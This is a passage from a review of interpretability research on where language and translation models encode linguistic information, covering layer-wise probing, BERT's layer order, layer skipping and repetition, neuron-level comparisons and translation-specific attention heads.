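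Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured such curves in 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate probes for a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*, and for its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes for inflection were right at least 90% of the time at every layer of every model. A curve this flat gives no clue to where a model works out inflection. (In English there may be little to work out, since an ending such as *-ed* gives most of it away.)

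Accuracy for the base form started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, in one model from 90% to 30%. The accuracy of a probe with a small hidden layer, which can pick up non-linear patterns, fell much less. Part of the fall therefore seems to reflect a change in how the information is encoded rather than a loss of information, although a more flexible probe can also memorise more.

### Word structure and syntax in translation encoders

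Depth is somewhat easier to interpret in a stacked LSTM, because each layer receives the output of the layer below and no residual stream carries information from earlier layers around it. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) probed such encoders with up to four layers, each with 500 neurons per reading direction. They trained most of the models on about 2.5 million sentence pairs from news, talks and the European Parliament, then froze the weights and trained logistic-regression probes on the hidden states.

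Layer 1 was best for predicting parts of speech and detailed tags that record case, gender, number and tense. In most language pairs, accuracy then fell gradually with each layer. Higher layers were better for syntax, where the probe received the vectors of two related words and had to name their relation, such as subject or object. Layer 4 was the best single layer for this in every language pair but one, where layer 3 was best. With all layers, the English probe was right 93.4% of the time. Always guessing the most frequent relation for each pair of words was right 67.1% of the time, so memorising word pairs cannot explain all of the probe's success.

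The advantage of the upper layers depended on the relation between the two words. Layer 4 was up to 20 to 25% better than layer 1 for loose or distant relations, such as subordinate clauses and items in a list, but hardly better for relations between a noun and its article or a verb and its auxiliary. The advantage also grew with the distance between the words. As they moved further apart, accuracy dropped by as much as 25% in the low layers but by under 5% in the upper layers.

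Depth matters most in these cases. On CCG supertags, the differences between layers were small. The table gives the percentage accuracy for four encoders from models that translate English into different languages.

| Target language | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.15 | 88.70 | 88.80 | 89.50 | 91.60 |
| Czech | 84.90 | 86.20 | 86.60 | 85.10 | 89.90 |
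| French | 87.70 | 88.60 | 88.10 | 88.80 | 91.30 |
| Spanish | 87.55 | 88.10 | 88.35 | 88.90 | 91.20 |

Neighbouring layers mostly differ by less than a point, and layer 4 scores between 0.2 and 1.35 points higher than layer 1. Adding the other three layers to the best one gains between 2.1 and 3.3 points. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the encoder learns syntax mainly in its higher layers but that the information is at least partly distributed across the network. They found the same for word structure, where all layers together did significantly better than layer 1 alone. However, the probe that uses all layers has four times as many inputs as the single-layer probes, so some of its advantage may come from its size rather than from information that the best layer lacks.

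Two controls tested whether the rise with depth depends on learning to translate. In networks with random weights, layer 1 gave higher accuracy than the plain word vectors, presumably because even a random LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each state. Accuracy then fell sharply in the layers above, so stacking layers is not enough to produce the rise. The other control was an autoencoder, a network with the same design trained to reproduce its English input. Its accuracy on syntactic relations also rose with depth, but only to about 80% at layer 4, compared with 88% for the translation models.

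The gap also appeared in semantic tags. The translation models improved slightly with depth, from about 87.8% at layer 1 to between 88.1% and 88.6% at layer 4, while the autoencoder fell from 84.5% to 82.1%. It reproduced sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, so the quality of a network's output is a poor guide to how much grammar a probe can find inside it. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, compared results from several earlier papers and found the same advantage of translation over autoencoding for parts of speech. They suggest that copying is too easy a task to require grammar. (How language modelling changes the profile is a matter for the matched comparisons in the next section.)

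### The pipeline account of BERT

Before neural networks, language-processing systems usually worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order. They ran eight probing tasks on the 24-layer version and used two measures that draw on several layers at once.

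For the first measure, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers,

*m* = *s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*ₙ*h*ₙ

where the weights *s*ₖ are positive, sum to one and are learned together with the probe. A large weight means that the probe found that layer useful. The second measure is a gain. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to layer *k* and everything below it, and recorded how much the score rose when layer *k* joined:

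Δₖ = Score(layers 0 to *k*) − Score(layers 0 to *k* − 1)

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Syntax was also easier to localise than meaning. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for some semantic tasks were close to uniform. Scores on those semantic tasks kept improving through nearly all the layers.

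The average layer, Σ *k* *s*ₖ, does not show how widely the weights *s*ₖ are spread. It is 12 both when layers 0 to 24 have equal weights and when layer 12 has all the weight. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform.

The two measures agreed on the order of the tasks but not on the depth. Most of the gain came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. The arithmetic of the residual stream supplies another reason. Writing each *h*ₖ as a sum of additions, and ignoring the rescaling, turns the weighted average into

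*m* = *h*₀ + Σⱼ (*s*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *s*ₙ) *u*ⱼ

The probe multiplies the addition from layer *j* by the sum of the weights on layer *j* and all the layers above it. A probe that puts its whole weight on layer 15 therefore receives the full additions of layers 1 to 15. A peak at layer 15 shows that the useful information has accumulated by that depth, but any of the layers below may have produced it. This fits Tenney and colleagues' observation that the largest weights tend to lie on or just after the last layers that improve the score.

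The order held only on average. In a sentence beginning *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes first labelled *toronto* as a city, then as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". A strict pipeline would have determined the type of name before the roles. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it.

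Later work cast doubt on this account. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied the mixing method to a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. The weights formed smooth curves even though the probe had no information about the order of the layers, which suggests that the models add and remove information gradually rather than in distinct stages. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe, which also accounted for a word's position in the sentence, the stage of training and the random seed, revealed stronger regularities than those linked to depth. They doubt that depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

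### Where information first appears

A tagger's place in a hand-built pipeline is where it adds the tags, however long later programs go on using them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, applied this standard to BERT. They measured what each layer adds to the one directly below it:

gain at layer *k* = Acc(layers *k* and *k* − 1 together) − Acc(layer *k* − 1)

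The probe receives both layers to account for information that layer *k* has dropped. A layer's share of the total is its positive gain divided by the sum of all positive gains, so tasks of different difficulty can be compared.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, on two pairs of tasks. The first pair separates words that have their usual part of speech from words that do not, such as *run*, which is usually a verb, used as a noun. The second pair involves predicting the position of a word's parent in the syntax tree (the word it depends on) or of its grandparent. In each pair, the second task should need more context, and therefore deeper layers if the pipeline account is right. The table gives averages over the seven models.

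| Property | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gain in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Syntactic parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Syntactic grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Probe accuracy peaks in the middle of the network, but most of the information is already available several layers earlier. For parts of speech, unusual cases peak later than usual ones in accuracy but earlier in gain. The largest gain usually comes as soon as the model can combine a word with its neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann took this as a sign that the features these probes rely on are shallower than the accuracy curves suggest.

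Accuracy gains can also understate what later layers contribute, because a layer that raises accuracy from 65% to 90% leaves little for later ones to add, however much they refine the representation. The results varied widely between models. The first three layers supplied 79% of the gain for syntactic parents in the Czech model but only 27% in the Hebrew one. Accuracy on unusual parts of speech peaked at layer 4 in one model and layer 11 in another. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear, but the layer where one BERT model encodes a property is evidently a weak guide to where another does. The joint neuron probe of Durrani and colleagues found part-of-speech neurons mostly in lower layers, but BERT was an exception.

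### Broad and narrow profiles

More recent work has extended layer-wise probing to larger models and to aspects of meaning that grammatical labels leave out. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) collected 58 measures of how people use and experience words, including how common a word is, how pleasant or concrete people rate it, and how strongly they associate it with touch or taste. They then trained linear probes to predict these measures from a word's vector at every layer of five BERT-style encoders and five GPT-style decoders.

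How widely the information was spread depended more on the individual model than on the class of architecture. RoBERTa-Large had a broad profile, with nearly the same score over much of its depth. The score of Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle and dropped steeply towards the input and output. Decoders tended to have narrower profiles, but several had profiles as broad as those of the encoders, and some encoders had pronounced peaks. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture from that of size, because the decoders have 14 to 32 billion parameters and the encoders have at most 0.6 billion.

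The profiles also depended on how the experimenters obtained the vectors. They gave the models each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or in 50 natural sentences, averaging the vectors from the sentences. Scores for words without context peaked later and varied more between layers. With context, large parts of the network kept 80 to 90% of the best layer's score. A property that appears localised may therefore look widely available when the probe uses words in sentences.

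The order of the properties was more stable than their spread. Word frequency was most readable in earlier layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared the average depth of each property across models and found rank correlations above 0.3 between all pairs of models and above 0.7 between some models of the same class. This supports a general progression from word form and usage towards meaning, though many of the 58 measures overlap and the progression need not occur in separate stages.

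The final layer was never the best for any property in any model when measured by selectivity, here the probe's score on the real values minus its score on shuffled ones. The shuffled scores were negative, as low as −0.58, so selectivity is higher than the raw score, especially where the probe overfits most. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by the raw score. In the decoders, it contained less than 1% by either score, so the weakness of their last layers does not depend on the scoring.

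### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

These curves don't show which layers a model needs. Belinkov and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probing for syntax doesn't explain how well models do on targeted syntax tests. A more direct test is to leave a layer out. In a residual network, skipping layer *k* removes *u*ₖ and passes *h*ₖ₋₁ unchanged to the next layer. The later layers still run, but their additions change because their input has changed.

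Transformers usually still work well when a single layer is removed. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found that skipping any one layer of RoBERTa except the first often made little or no difference. Skipping several consecutive layers did more harm, though how much depended on the task. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers badly affected judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, while performance on sentiment analysis held up until three or four were skipped. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

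*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tested both deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, leaving the models' predictions spread over many possible words. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer. Swapping the final two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact. GPT-2 was also more robust in general. One suspected reason is dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons and probably encourages redundancy. Another is that each GPT-2 layer contains fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

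The importance of the first layer fits the gains that Kunz and Kuhlmann measured better than it fits accuracy curves that peak in the middle layers. The match is loose, because their gains extended over the first three layers, and because deleting the first layer also gives every later layer an input unlike anything it received in training.

A model may tolerate the loss of any single layer but not of many, so deleting layers one at a time does not show how well it works without several. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. When an algorithm chose the layers and avoided consecutive ones, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the eight could be consecutive, it kept 40%. On HumanEval,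 a programming test, the figures were 60% and 8%. Choosing layers at random or at regular intervals also did much worse than the algorithm, so spacing alone does not explain the difference.

Robustness to deletion indicates that the middle layers can work with each other's output, but they perform different functions. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested this in the 32-layer Llama2-7B and in BERT-Large by replacing a stretch of middle layers with copies of the centre layer, so that the same layer ran many times in a row. Performance fell quickly as the stretch grew, and this did more damage than any other change the study tried, including leaving the layers out.

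*From Growing to Looping* (2026) kept all of a model's original layers and ran a block of four middle layers, starting around layer 10, a second time. This improved results on simple reasoning tasks without any further training. The paper also tested looped models, which are trained to run the same layers several times. These were less robust to swapping layers than ordinary models, so reusing layers in training does not make their order less important.

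*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) mapped the effect of skipping and repeating blocks of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions from six fields. Skipping or repeating blocks that straddled layer 6 made accuracy collapse, while skipping blocks after layer 25 had roughly no effect on accuracy. The same two boundaries appeared when the experimenters converted each layer's state into next-word predictions and compared the predictions between layers. In LLaDA-8B, the layers that the algorithm could spare were mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the network. The location of spare layers therefore varies between models, much as the probing profiles do.

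Skipping a layer affects every word and every property at once, so a fall in accuracy does not show which information the model has lost. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the test by intervening on punctuation marks at each layer. In several layers of GPT-2, punctuation marks were necessary and sufficient to preserve the model's performance. The pattern differed sharply between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma.

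## Translation models compared with language models

Most of the studies so far looked at either translation models or language models, and they differ in so many other ways that their results show little about how the two types compare. Dalvi and colleagues compared the two types directly. They trained an LSTM translation model on sentence pairs and an LSTM language model on the source side of the same pairs, then ranked the neurons of both with the same kind of probe.

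To see how widely each model spreads information, Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on only the top 10% of neurons and another on only the bottom 10%. The two probes would score equally well if every neuron were equally informative, and the gap between them grows as information becomes more concentrated in the top neurons. Averaged over four sets of labels, the gap was 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that the translation model distributes information more, but added that the difference might instead come from the models' design, since their translation encoder reads a sentence in both directions and their language model reads only from left to right.

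### A closer look at the gap

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. The table below, calculated from the accuracies that Dalvi and colleagues published, shows the accuracy with the top 10% of neurons minus the accuracy with the bottom 10%. "New probe" means a probe trained on the selected neurons alone. "Original probe" means the probe trained on all the neurons, then tested with the unselected ones set to zero.

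| Labels | Translation, new probe | Language model, new probe | Translation, original probe | Language model, original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 16.3 | 21.9 | 39.4 | 17.8 |
| English parts of speech | 8.5 | 23.4 | 54.0 | 35.8 |
| English semantic tags | 12.2 | 11.1 | 35.2 | 27.8 |
| German parts of speech | 14.3 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 23.0 |
| Average of these four | 12.8 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 26.1 |
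| French morphology | 7.7 | 17.9 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| German morphology | 3.9 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

With new probes, German parts of speech account for about 60% of the difference between the two averages. Without German parts of speech, the averages are 12.3 and 18.8. On English semantic tags, the translation model has the slightly larger gap. The morphological labels, which record details such as number and tense, fit the claim that translation spreads information more, but the published averages exclude them.

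With the original probe, the translation model has the larger gap on all four main sets of labels, so it looks more localised. For the three part-of-speech sets, this reverses the order found with new probes. On the morphological labels, the language model still has the larger gap.

The two measures can give different results because the gap with the original probe depends on how unevenly that probe divided its weight, while the gap with new probes depends on how unevenly the network divided the information. Suppose that neuron A carries the tense of a verb and neuron B carries an exact copy at half the strength. A probe with an L2 penalty gives B half the weight of A. Since B's signal is also half as strong, A supplies 80% of the evidence and B supplies 20%. If an experimenter sets A to zero, the original probe keeps only a fifth of its evidence and will make many mistakes. A new probe trained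 on B alone can use a larger weight and do as well as the original did with both neurons. The translation model has a large gap with the original probe and a small one with new probes, which is what spare copies would produce if the original probe had hardly used them.

### Unequal networks

One reason to expect such copies is that the translation encoder reads in both directions. Its forward and backward halves have both just read a word when they produce the hidden state for it, so both will normally carry information about that word, however the network learns to use it. The language model reads only forward.

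The same percentage may also stand for different numbers of neurons in the two models. The translation encoder has about 2,000. Dalvi and colleagues do not give a total for the language model, but two unidirectional layers of 500 neurons each would make 1,000. If so, 10% of the translation model should be compared with 20% of the language model, since both are about 200 neurons.

In the paper's results for 20% of neurons, the language model's average gap is 9.9 points with new probes, slightly below the translation model's 12.8 at 10%. With the original probe, the gap is 43.4, almost the same as the translation model's 44.7. Matching the number of neurons is not entirely fair either, because the bottom fifth of a ranking includes better neurons than the bottom tenth. Still, which model has the larger gap depends on whether the comparison matches percentages or numbers of neurons, a choice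 unrelated to translation or language modelling.

Much of these probes' accuracy may also come from memorising words. Labelling each French word with its most frequent part of speech is correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the probe on all of the language model's neurons. New probes on the top 10% of the language model's neurons are less accurate than this kind of most-frequent-label baseline on all six sets of labels, and those on the translation model's top 10% are less accurate on four. The gaps may therefore reflect how each model distributes information about word identity across its neurons more than how it distributes information about grammar.

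### Same data and same size

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, removed several of these differences. They trained translation models on 1 million or 5 million sentence pairs from an English-German news dataset, and language models on equally many sentences from its English side. They also trained some language models on up to 63 million sentences, which the comparison below leaves out. Every network had two layers of 1,000 neurons. In each layer of the translation encoder, 500 neurons read forwards and 500 backwards. To match this, they trained one language model to read forwards and another to read backwards, each with 500 neurons per layer, and joined their hidden states. They also trained an ordinary forward language model with 1,000 neurons per layer.

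The table shows how accurately probes predicted parts of speech and CCG supertags from the best layer of each network trained on 5 million sentences. In the last column, the probes had only 1% of their usual training data.

| Source of the prediction | Parts of speech | Supertags | Supertags, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
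| Forward language model | 94.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Translation encoder | 96.0 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.6 | 92.6 | 83.0 |

Reading direction matters far more than the training task. On supertags, the bidirectional language model beats the forward one by 8.6 points but the translation encoder by only 0.4. Dalvi and colleagues compared a bidirectional encoder with a forward language model, so they could have found a large difference even if the training task had no effect.

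Language modelling has a small but fairly consistent advantage. Even with 1 million training sentences, the bidirectional language model reached 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags, slightly more than the translation encoder with 5 million. Zhang and Bowman suggest that this may be because a language model, unlike a translation encoder, is trained to make a prediction at every word, and the probing tasks also require one label per word.

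The untrained LSTM predicts tags surprisingly well when the probe has plenty of training data. Even with random weights, an LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state, so Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to name the words around a given position. The untrained networks did better than any trained one, so training seems to replace some of the information about exact words with information closer to grammar.

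Where grammar can be read from a translation model also depends on whether the decoder uses attention. Zhang and Bowman trained some translation models without it, so the decoder no longer had access to the encoder's state for each word. Accuracy on parts of speech barely changed at the first layer, from 95.9% to 95.8%, but fell from 96.0% to 92.9% at the second. Both models were trained on the same sentences, so translation models do not all share one pattern across layers.

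These figures measure how much grammar a probe can read from a whole layer, not how many neurons encode it. The bidirectional language model would be much better to compare with a translation encoder when counting neurons, but Zhang and Bowman did not rank individual neurons.

### Three objectives in one Transformer

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran a similar comparison on Transformers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained a translation model, a left-to-right language model and a masked language model with the same architecture, source sentences and initial weights. Each network they examined had six layers of 512 neurons. The findings held when they repeated the experiments with different random initial weights, with English-French as well as English-German data, and with between 2.5 million and 38 million sentences.

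Their first measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Estimating it directly for vectors of 512 numbers is very difficult, so Voita and colleagues sorted the vectors into groups. At each layer they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, and used an automatic method to divide them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then calculated

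*I*(*W*; *C*) = Σ *p*(*w*, *c*) log₂ [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*))]

where *w* is a word, *c* is a cluster and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose there are four equally common words. If each cluster contains vectors for only one of them, the cluster reveals the word completely and the mutual information is 2 bits. If each cluster mixes two words equally, it is 1 bit.

In the left-to-right language model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer while information about the next word rose. The translation encoder also lost information about the current word, but much less, which makes sense because the decoder still needs to know exactly which word to translate. In the masked model, information about the current word fell through the lower layers and then returned in the top two. Voita and colleagues describe this as two stages, in which the model first builds a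 general representation of the context and then predicts which word belongs in the position.

Their other main measure compares two sets of vectors for the same words, such as two layers of one model or the same layer in two models. Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in each set such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Voita and colleagues used a version that averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activity. The result is 1 when each set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 when the two sets are uncorrelated.

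By this measure, changing the training objective altered a network far more than changing its random initial weights. The translation encoder and the masked model were more similar to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Both have access to the whole sentence, and both focus on the current word, which the translation model has to translate and the masked model has to reconstruct. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the previous layer did. The changes did not shrink steadily in the language models, because those models also have to discard information about their input and use the rest to make a prediction.

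This suggests another problem with comparing an encoder to a language model. A translation model represents the source sentence in its encoder and makes predictions in its decoder, while a left-to-right language model does both in one stack of layers. For the translation models, Dalvi and colleagues recorded activations only from the encoder. If information about the current word is less widely available in a language model, one reason may be that the model is replacing it with information about the next word.

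To find out what mattered most in each layer, Voita and colleagues looked at which vectors were closest together. At the translation encoder's last layer, occurrences of the same word were still arranged roughly by their position in the sentence. In the language models this order faded. The left-to-right language model first accumulated information about the part of a supertag that concerns earlier words. It then lost this information as it gained information about the part that concerns later words, a change that a probe for the whole supertag would miss.

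They also blocked the other words in a sentence from attending to one word at a given layer, and measured how much the other words' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation model. In an earlier study, Voita and colleagues had found a single attention head in that layer which tended to attend to the rarest words in each sentence, for every language pair they tried. The extreme influence disappeared when they retrained the translation model with a tenth of the input words replaced at random, so they concluded that it was probably a result of overfitting. A very localised function may therefore come from a detail of the training rather than from the needs of translation.

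Neither of the main measures distinguishes localised from distributed encoding within a layer. Canonical correlation gives the same result when the axes are rotated, as in the earlier example where tense and number lay along two diagonals. The clusters depend on the distances between vectors, which rotation also leaves unchanged. Voita and colleagues show that the training objective affects which layers hold which information, but these measures would give the same results for a network that uses one neuron per property and a rotated copy that spreads every property over all 512 neurons.

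### Modern models and the missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a neuron-level comparison of two matched modern Transformers, one trained to translate and the other to model language. Comparing two well-known models would not fill this gap, because the two types have become less alike. According to *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025), a typical translation model has between 100 million and 10 billion parameters and learns from pairs of sentences. The largest language models may have trillions of parameters, usually have no separate encoder, and learn mainly from text in one language. Any difference between their neurons could therefore come from size, data, design or objective.

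Two projects each provide part of what such a comparison would need. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) offers pairs of Transformers, an encoder and a left-to-right decoder, trained on the same data with the same recipe. This isolates much of the difference in reading direction and objective, but neither is a translation model. *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) trains both an encoder-decoder network and a single decoder to translate. The single decoder has twice as many layers as the other network's decoder, so it has only about 10% fewer parameters than the whole encoder-decoder network. A neuron count on these two networks would show the effect of the design with the task held fixed.

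*Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It examines SeamlessM4T v2, an encoder-decoder translation model from Meta, and Qwen2-Audio, a decoder-only language model from Alibaba, both of which process speech as well as text. The study investigates whether a model uses the same neurons to represent a language, such as German, in speech and in text.

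The researchers had the models translate German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese sentences into English, from both text and synthetic speech. The study counts a coordinate of almost any internal vector as a "neuron", in attention modules as well as feed-forward blocks. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences by its average activation and checked how consistently those in one language ranked highest. They then took the top 1,000 neurons for each language in speech and the top 1,000 in text, and measured what share of one set also appeared in the other.

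The language neurons overlapped by only 5 to 7% in SeamlessM4T and by 45 to 47% in Qwen2-Audio. Randomly chosen neurons from the same parts of the networks overlapped by 14 to 16%, so the language neurons of SeamlessM4T were more separate than random ones. In Qwen2-Audio, all of the overlap was between neurons for the same language. In SeamlessM4T, most of the overlap was between neurons for the same language at the first word of the translation, but by the sixth word much of it was between neurons for related languages.

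The neurons were also in different places. In Qwen2-Audio, they were always concentrated in the late feed-forward blocks. In SeamlessM4T, they were mostly in the middle layers of the speech encoder but in the first layer of the text encoder, where spelling and script already identify the language. In its decoder, they were mostly in self-attention at the first output word and in cross-attention, which reads from the encoder, at the eleventh. A study of only the first output word could therefore misidentify where a translation decoder encodes the input language.

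Nakai and colleagues also tested which neurons control the output language. They selected neurons while the models were transcribing speech, then set them to their median values for a different language. In SeamlessM4T, changing the neurons selected at the eleventh word switched an average of 81% of the transcribed output to the new language's script, and 40% when the task was to repeat written text. In Qwen2-Audio, the same procedure never switched more than 37% of a transcription, and often switched almost none. Qwen2-Audio, whose language neurons overlapped more between speech and text, was harder to control through individual neurons.

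This contrast cannot be attributed to translation itself, because the two models' speech encoders were also trained differently. Qwen2-Audio's encoder came from Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech, so its speech vectors may already have resembled text vectors. SeamlessM4T's encoder had been trained on speech alone. Nakai and colleagues consider this difference a possible explanation, but two models are too few to test it.

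### Language groups in single feed-forward neurons

A simpler method needs no recordings. In the last feed-forward block of a Transformer, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the neuron's vector by the same matrix therefore shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. In *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, Ruiz Wilson (2024) did this for all 4,096 neurons in the final block of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. He then worked out which languages the most strongly affected words came from.

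The neuron with the narrowest range of languages mostly promoted words from the Bantu family. Another suppressed words from Bosnian, Macedonian and Cyrillic-script Serbian, which are closely related. A third was associated with both written forms of Norwegian and with Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian and Latin-script Serbian. A neuron with no preferred language suppressed punctuation marks.

The Norwegian and Balkan neuron illustrates that a neuron's output does not have to stand for one thing. It could still help identify Norwegian reliably if other neurons active at the same time ruled out Croatian, which would be a distributed code as Hinton and colleagues define it. The Bantu neuron looks more localised, but it covers a group of languages rather than one. Ruiz Wilson only read the weights, so his results do not show how often these neurons are active or whether the translations would change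 without them.

### Which parts of a language model translate

Large language models can now translate well without having been built for it, so researchers can look for the parts of a language model involved in translation. Most of this research studies attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so "localised" here means concentrated in a few heads out of hundreds, and each head has many coordinates.

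Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied how LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, translates single words. Their prompts gave an English word and then the Chinese name for the Chinese language, so that the next word should be the translation. A second version replaced the language name with the word "Nothing". They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second version into the first, kept other activations as they were, and measured how much the score of the correct translation changed.

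Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score by more than 1%. Most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Some attended to the source word, some to the name of the language or to punctuation that signals a translation, and some to neighbouring words. Language pairs that shared a source or target language had over 60% of these heads in common. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling randomly chosen heads changed it by at most about 2 points.

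The feed-forward blocks had much larger effects. Those in the first half of the network made almost no difference, but those after layer 15 could change the score by more than 5%, and the last one changed it by about 70%. When the model translated from German or Russian into Chinese, the middle blocks produced vectors closer to the English word than to the source or the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses English as a bridge.

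They then fine-tuned only the important heads on translation data, changing less than 5% of the model's parameters. This raised BLEU for English-to-Chinese translation from 17.0 to 30.7, slightly above the 30.3 reached by fine-tuning every parameter. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters in random components raised it to 26.4, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on finding the important heads.

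*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) also supports the division of labour between heads and late feed-forward blocks. It tested a model that answers questions about images. Copying the outputs of certain "language heads" from a run in one language into a run in another changed the language of the answer in 95% of cases on one task and 88% on a second. When the experimenters held the last three feed-forward blocks at their original values, the figures dropped to 1% and 5%. Holding the other heads in those layers fixed had little effect. The language heads seem to carry the choice of language, and the late feed-forward blocks seem to turn it into a particular word.

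Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, moved from words to whole sentences and separated the choice of language from the preservation of meaning. Their normal prompt contained five example translations and a new sentence to translate, with no instructions. To remove the information about the target language, they replaced the translations in the examples with correct ones in a mixture of other languages. To remove the idea of equivalent meaning, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language. For each head *l*, they put its average output from normal prompts into a run on a corrupted prompt and calculated

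Δ*ₗ* = log *p*(*y* | corrupted prompt, head *l* restored) − log *p*(*y* | corrupted prompt)

where *y* is the correct next word. A large value means that this one head brings back much of what the corruption removed.

They applied this to models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families in 20 translation directions, and found that fewer than 1% of heads stood out. The heads for language and for meaning were largely different, though they overlapped more than chance would predict. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the overlap between the top 5% of each kind was 0.13, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. This means the two sets shared about 23% of their heads, compared with 5% for two random sets.

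Adding the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of head let the model translate from the source sentence alone about as well as it did with explicit instructions. Both kinds were necessary. When the model translated out of English, switching off 1% of the language heads made it switch between languages within a sentence. When it translated into English, it stayed in English without those heads, but switching off the meaning heads ruined the translation. Lasnier and colleagues think the model stayed in English because it was trained on mostly English text, which makes English its default, so a head that is essential in one direction may hardly matter in the other.

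The meaning heads' outputs were similar in all translation directions, and outputs from one language pair mostly worked for another. The language heads' outputs were specific to the target language. For French, the words closest to the top language head's output in a smaller Gemma model included *French*, *Quebec* and *France*.

Lasnier and colleagues also looked for the heads that earlier studies had reported. Of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues found most important for English to Chinese, four were language heads. This is expected, because replacing the name of the language with "Nothing" mainly removes information about the target language. The fifth, which Zhang and colleagues had ranked first, had almost no effect in the new test. The heads that another team had identified as matching each translated word to its source word did not appear in either group. All three studies found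 a small set of heads that matter for translation, but the heads they found depended on what each test removed from the prompt.

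## Removing neurons and heads to see what the output depends on

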